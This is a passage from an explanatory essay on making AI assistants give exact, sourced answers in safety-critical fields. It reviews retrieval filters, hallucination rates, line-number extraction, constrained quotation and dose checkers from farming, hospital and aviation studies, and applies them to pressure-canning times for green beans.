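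Reza and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake happens in farming. They ran searches for 400 deliberately difficult questions, which used slang, dialect or ambiguous descriptions of diseases, and checked the five passages returned for each. They counted a result as wrong-crop if at least one passage named another crop and not the right one. An unrestricted search produced such a result for 146 questions, or 36.5 percent.

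Giving the search program the correct crop reduced this only to 121 questions, because the program favored passages about that crop but could still return others. A final filter discarded any passage that mentioned only other crops, which reduced the count to zero.

That zero partly reflects how the researchers counted errors. The filter recognizes crops from a list of names, and they used the same list to count the errors, so neither the filter nor the count could detect a crop missing from the list. They therefore read the titles in 30 of the filtered results themselves. Four of the 30 included carrots, sweet potatoes or forest trees, which suggests that some wrong-crop passages still get through, though 30 results are too few for a precise rate.

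Filtering out passages about the wrong crops doesn't guarantee the right advice either. The researchers checked 120 of the questions and found that the five passages included one on the correct disease for only 20, with or without the filter. The canning equivalent would be a search that returned only pages about beans, most of them about dried beans or freezing.

Location needs the same care. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, built a system for North Carolina that tags extension documents by place and year and ranks nearby ones higher:

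**Score = (1 − α) × similarity + α ÷ (1 + distance)**

Similarity measures how closely the passage matches the question, and α is the weight given to location, such as 0.5. Suppose a farmer in Alabama asks about a herbicide. A local page with a similarity of 0.70 and a distance of 0 scores 0.85. A Georgia label with a similarity of 0.85 and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.88, so it ranks first. This ranking may be harmless for lawn advice, but if the Georgia label is for a special local need, following it in Alabama is illegal.

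Legal limits and canning conditions need a filter that excludes every mismatch. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a pest-control assistant for Ghana. The assistant stores answers that extension officers have approved, and can reuse one only if the crop, pest and growth stage all match the new question. If any differs, the match score drops to zero, however similar the wording is.

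### What models do with the right passage

Even when given the right passage, a language model may add something that isn't in it. *KrishokChat*, an earlier benchmark from the group behind KrishokTech, measured how often this happens. One of its tests has questions about treating pests and diseases or applying fertilizer, with answers from Bangladeshi government publications. The researchers ran six models on a sample of about 350 of these questions, first without the correct passage and then with it. Software compared the chemicals and doses in each answer with those in the source.

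| Model | Correct from memory | Unsupported from memory | Correct with passage | Unsupported with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 43.64% | 15.90% | 51.73% | 4.91% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.73% | 9.83% | 54.05% | 4.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.43% | 1.73% | 30.64% | 5.49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.29% | 2.02% | 41.33% | 4.62% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 32.92% | 9.47% | 49.79% | 7.00% |
| KrishokChat-4B | 35.55% | 8.96% | 34.97% | 6.07% |

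Even with the correct passage, the models gave unsupported chemical advice in 4.05 to 7.00 percent of cases. The passage greatly reduced these errors in Gemini and Gemma but increased them in Llama and Qwen, because their answers from memory had been noncommittal. KrishokChat-4B, which the researchers had trained on their own data, was no more accurate with the passage.

The scores for correct answers are low partly because the chemical, dose and unit all had to match exactly. The models are also small, inexpensive or older, and today's best ones may do better. But the test always supplied the right passage. A deployed system has to find the passage itself, so any retrieval mistakes would add to these error rates.

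### Printing the source's own lines

*Extraction* means answering with passages copied from the source instead of rewriting them. A simple way is to tell the model to copy the relevant sentences, but it still generates each word and can change one. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested a method that removes this risk for hospital guidelines.

The model first selects one guideline from a list of topics. Software numbers the guideline's lines and gives them to the model with the question. The model outputs line numbers, such as "12–18," and the software prints those lines from the stored document. Because the model doesn't write any of the text the doctor sees, it can't change a dose, though it can select the wrong guideline or lines.

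The researchers tried this on 96 questions about acute care at University College London Hospital, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. Three clinicians compared the answers with the original guidelines. They also rated a more concise method, in which the model copied the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and labeled any critical to safety.

| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Concise method |
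|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| Irrelevant answer (rated separately) | 4.2% | 6.2% |

In the line-number method, the model had instructions to include a line when unsure, which helps explain why its answers had extra material but no major omissions. The concise method left out important material in 16 of the 96 answers, despite a specific instruction to include safety-critical sentences. For canning, the longer answers are better, since leaving out the altitude adjustment could be dangerous. But an extra line can also do harm, as when a cook canning quarts sees the 20-minute time for pints.

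The clinicians found no major omissions, but a true rate of up to about 3 percent remains plausible, by the same calculation as for the earlier accuracy tests. They also judged four answers irrelevant, and those presumably lacked what the doctor needed, although none counted as a major omission. All three clinicians rated the same answers for only 12 questions. They all agreed on relevance for three of these and on completeness for six, and most of their disagreements were between neighboring ratings.

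Document length matters too. The hospital's guidelines averaged 746 words, while the national guidelines averaged more than 5,000. On the national guidelines, GPT-5 mini selected so many lines that its answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. The line-number method worked better after another step narrowed the text to about 800 words. A canning system should therefore store each food's procedure as a separate document rather than the whole vegetable chapter as one.

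If no topic fits, the method's prompt tells the model to choose the closest one. This would cause trouble in canning, because a model asked about a family salsa could choose *Choice Salsa* and print its 15-minute processing time word for word. The list of topics needs a "none of these" option.

The study also left out tables, where canning times usually appear. As plain text, the bean row for quarts is "Quarts 25 11 12 13 14 10 15," which is useless without the column headings. The model should identify the row and column, and software should print the number with its headings and any footnotes.

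### Allowing only words from the source

Some answers need both explanation and quotation, but a model may put words in quotation marks that aren't in the source. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, prevent this by limiting which words the model can choose. Their work is meant for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where technicians must follow approved manuals exactly.

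The probabilities that a language model uses to pick its next piece of text come from a score for every item in its vocabulary:

**Probability of an item = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all items**

In this system, the model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket, which starts a quotation. Software then limits its choices to the closing bracket and tokens (words or parts of words) that continue an unbroken stretch of text in a retrieved document. It does this by setting the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. After the closing bracket, the model can write freely again.

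Every bracketed quotation is therefore an exact copy. Earlier methods that mix writing and quoting copied fewer than 40 percent of quotations exactly in technical subjects. With the constraint, every model tested copied almost perfectly, but the text was somewhat less fluent.

But an exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out part of a sentence. Penn State's sheet says that green beans "cannot be safely canned in a boiling water bath." The constraint would allow the model to quote only "safely canned in a boiling water bath," which reverses the meaning. Requiring the model to quote whole sentences would prevent this.

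The constraint also doesn't ensure that the model quotes the right document. If the system has retrieved both the bean table and the asparagus table, the model can follow "Quarts" with either 25 or 40. Nor does the constraint apply outside the brackets, so the model could quote 25 minutes correctly and then add that 20 is usually enough. For the bean question, a table lookup is simpler and safer. Constrained quotation is more useful for instructions written as sentences, such as how to vent the canner.

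### Checking the numbers

If a model writes part of the answer, software can check its numbers before the user sees them. The check has to compare the answer with the one row and column that fit the user's case, because a wrong number may still appear elsewhere in the source. The bean table, for example, contains both 14 and 20, but neither is right for a cook with quart jars and a dial gauge at 5,000 feet.

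KrishokTech compares each dose with the retrieved passage and with the range that Bangladesh's agricultural research institutes permit. It deletes any sentence whose dose fails the check. To test this, Reza and colleagues inserted 118 errors into 38 answers they had already verified. The checker caught 114 of the errors and rejected none of the original answers.

In a larger, harder test, the checker caught 296 of 350 inserted errors (84.6 percent). It found every overdose and underdose, but only 85 percent of wrong chemicals, 73 percent of wrong units and 65 percent of invented waiting periods before harvest. A system that recognizes wrong amounts may still miss "tablespoon" in place of "teaspoon," so a canning checker would need to check the unit, the jar and the altitude along with the number. Both tests used errors the researchers had made up, which may differ from the mistakes a model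 makes.

Deleting a faulty sentence can leave an incomplete procedure that looks complete. If the checker removed the pressure from the bean answer, the cook would still read "process for 25 minutes." A canning assistant should withhold the whole answer, look up the row again and, if the check still fails, refer the cook to the source.

Shortening an answer after checking it can also remove a condition, so the assistant should check the final version. When researchers cut 100 long pesticide advisories to 160 characters for text messages, only 14 kept both the dose and the name of a chemical. A compressor designed to preserve these details kept both in 61.

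### Showing the source and referring the cook

Once the cook replies that the canner has a dial gauge, the assistant can answer that quarts of green beans at 4,001 to 6,000 feet need 25 minutes at 13 pounds. It should also give the steps that this time depends on. According to Penn State's sheet, the cook should leave 1 inch of space at the top of each jar, let steam escape for 10 minutes before closing the vent, and start timing only when the canner reaches the right pressure.

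The answer should name the guide and its edition and link to the table, ideally with the row highlighted. It should also repeat the altitude range and gauge type so the cook can notice if the assistant has misunderstood. A citation alone offers less protection. Reza and colleagues warn that users may take a citation as proof that every statement is correct. KrishokTech's own badge for checked answers means only that the dose check ran.

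A cook at 9,000 feet would need a different answer, because USDA's dial-gauge table stops at 8,000. Two documents from South Dakota State University (SDSU) Extension go higher and credit the national center, but they disagree. The web page *Canned Green Beans* gives 14 pounds for 8,001 to 10,000 feet, while a printable sheet (SDSU Extension, 2024) gives 15.

The 15-pound figure continues the table's pattern of adding one pound for every 2,000 feet. At 10,000 feet, being one pound short would make spores die about a quarter more slowly. The assistant can give the stricter figure, mention the conflict and suggest confirming it with an extension office, or it can suggest freezing instead. It shouldn't extend USDA's table on its own and present the result as USDA's.

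When no tested source covers a request, such as canning beans in half-gallon jars, the assistant should say so, suggest freezing and name someone who can help, such as a county office. It should do this before the cook fills the jars, since the office may take a day to reply.

In the Ghanaian system, software checks each new draft answer against a database of registered pesticides, then an extension officer approves or corrects it before it reaches a farmer. In a simulation with 1,240 cases, an AI judge found that 94 percent of answers met every policy rule. The system reused an approved answer in about 60 percent of cases, which saves officers' time. But approved answers can become outdated, so when an institution withdraws a procedure, the developer also has to delete stored answers based on it.

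### Systems already in use

The Extension Foundation's ExtensionBot searches a collection of extension documents and links to them. It scored 43 percent on herbicide labels in GROW's test, which shows that good sources don't ensure complete answers.

Penn State Extension's assistant, Tilva, also uses only vetted material. This excludes food blogs, but vetted material can still contain an error like the "0-8,000 ft" heading. There seems to be no published test of how accurately Tilva gives canning times.

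CropWizard, from the University of Illinois, answers farming questions by searching research papers and extension publications, and cites the ones it uses. Searching documents made little difference on the university's AI AgriBench benchmark, but it should matter much more for exact figures, such as those in a canning pressure table.

A developer could compare these systems by asking each one how to can quarts of beans at several altitudes, sometimes without specifying the type of gauge on the canner. The test should score failures to ask about the gauge separately, because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish an assistant that guesses from one that asks too often.

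### What institutions could publish

Much of this work would be easier if institutions also published their procedures as structured data. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Pressure Canning Summary Sheet for Judges, USDA Recommendations, With Altitude Adjustments* (2003) is already close, since it lists USDA's pressure-canning procedures in a common format by food, pack, jar, gauge and altitude. But it is a PDF, and when software converts a PDF to text, the numbers can lose their column headings.

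In a structured table, the cook's answer would be a single record: snap beans, hot or raw pack, quart jar, dial gauge, 4,001 to 6,000 feet, 13 pounds, 25 minutes. All the bean procedures would fit in 12 records, and an assistant could look up the right one without a language model having to interpret the layout. Software could also check that altitude bands don't overlap, that pressure never falls as altitude rises, and that quarts never need less time than pints.

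Each record should have a permanent identifier, a version number, the date of its last review and a link to the version it replaced. State extension services could then display the national record instead of retyping it, which would have prevented the two conflicting figures in South Dakota. If a university had a good reason to change a figure, it could publish its own version and explain why.

Institutions also need to record when they withdraw a procedure. If they only delete the page, old copies elsewhere still look valid. A notice identifying the procedure, the date and the reason for withdrawal would let developers remove every copy and warn users who had already received the procedure. The website Healthy Canning lists possible errors and withdrawn recommendations in the USDA guide, but it is independent and can't correct the guide on USDA's behalf.

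Test data would help process authorities more than cooks. The authorities would need the heating measurements, the target lethality and the calculated time before rounding to check a suspected misprint or a batch that was removed early.

Institutions could also list foods that have no tested canning procedure, such as pumpkin butter and white peaches, and give the reason for each. Without that list, an assistant that finds no procedure can't determine whether the food is unsafe to can, whether nobody has tested it, or whether the search failed.
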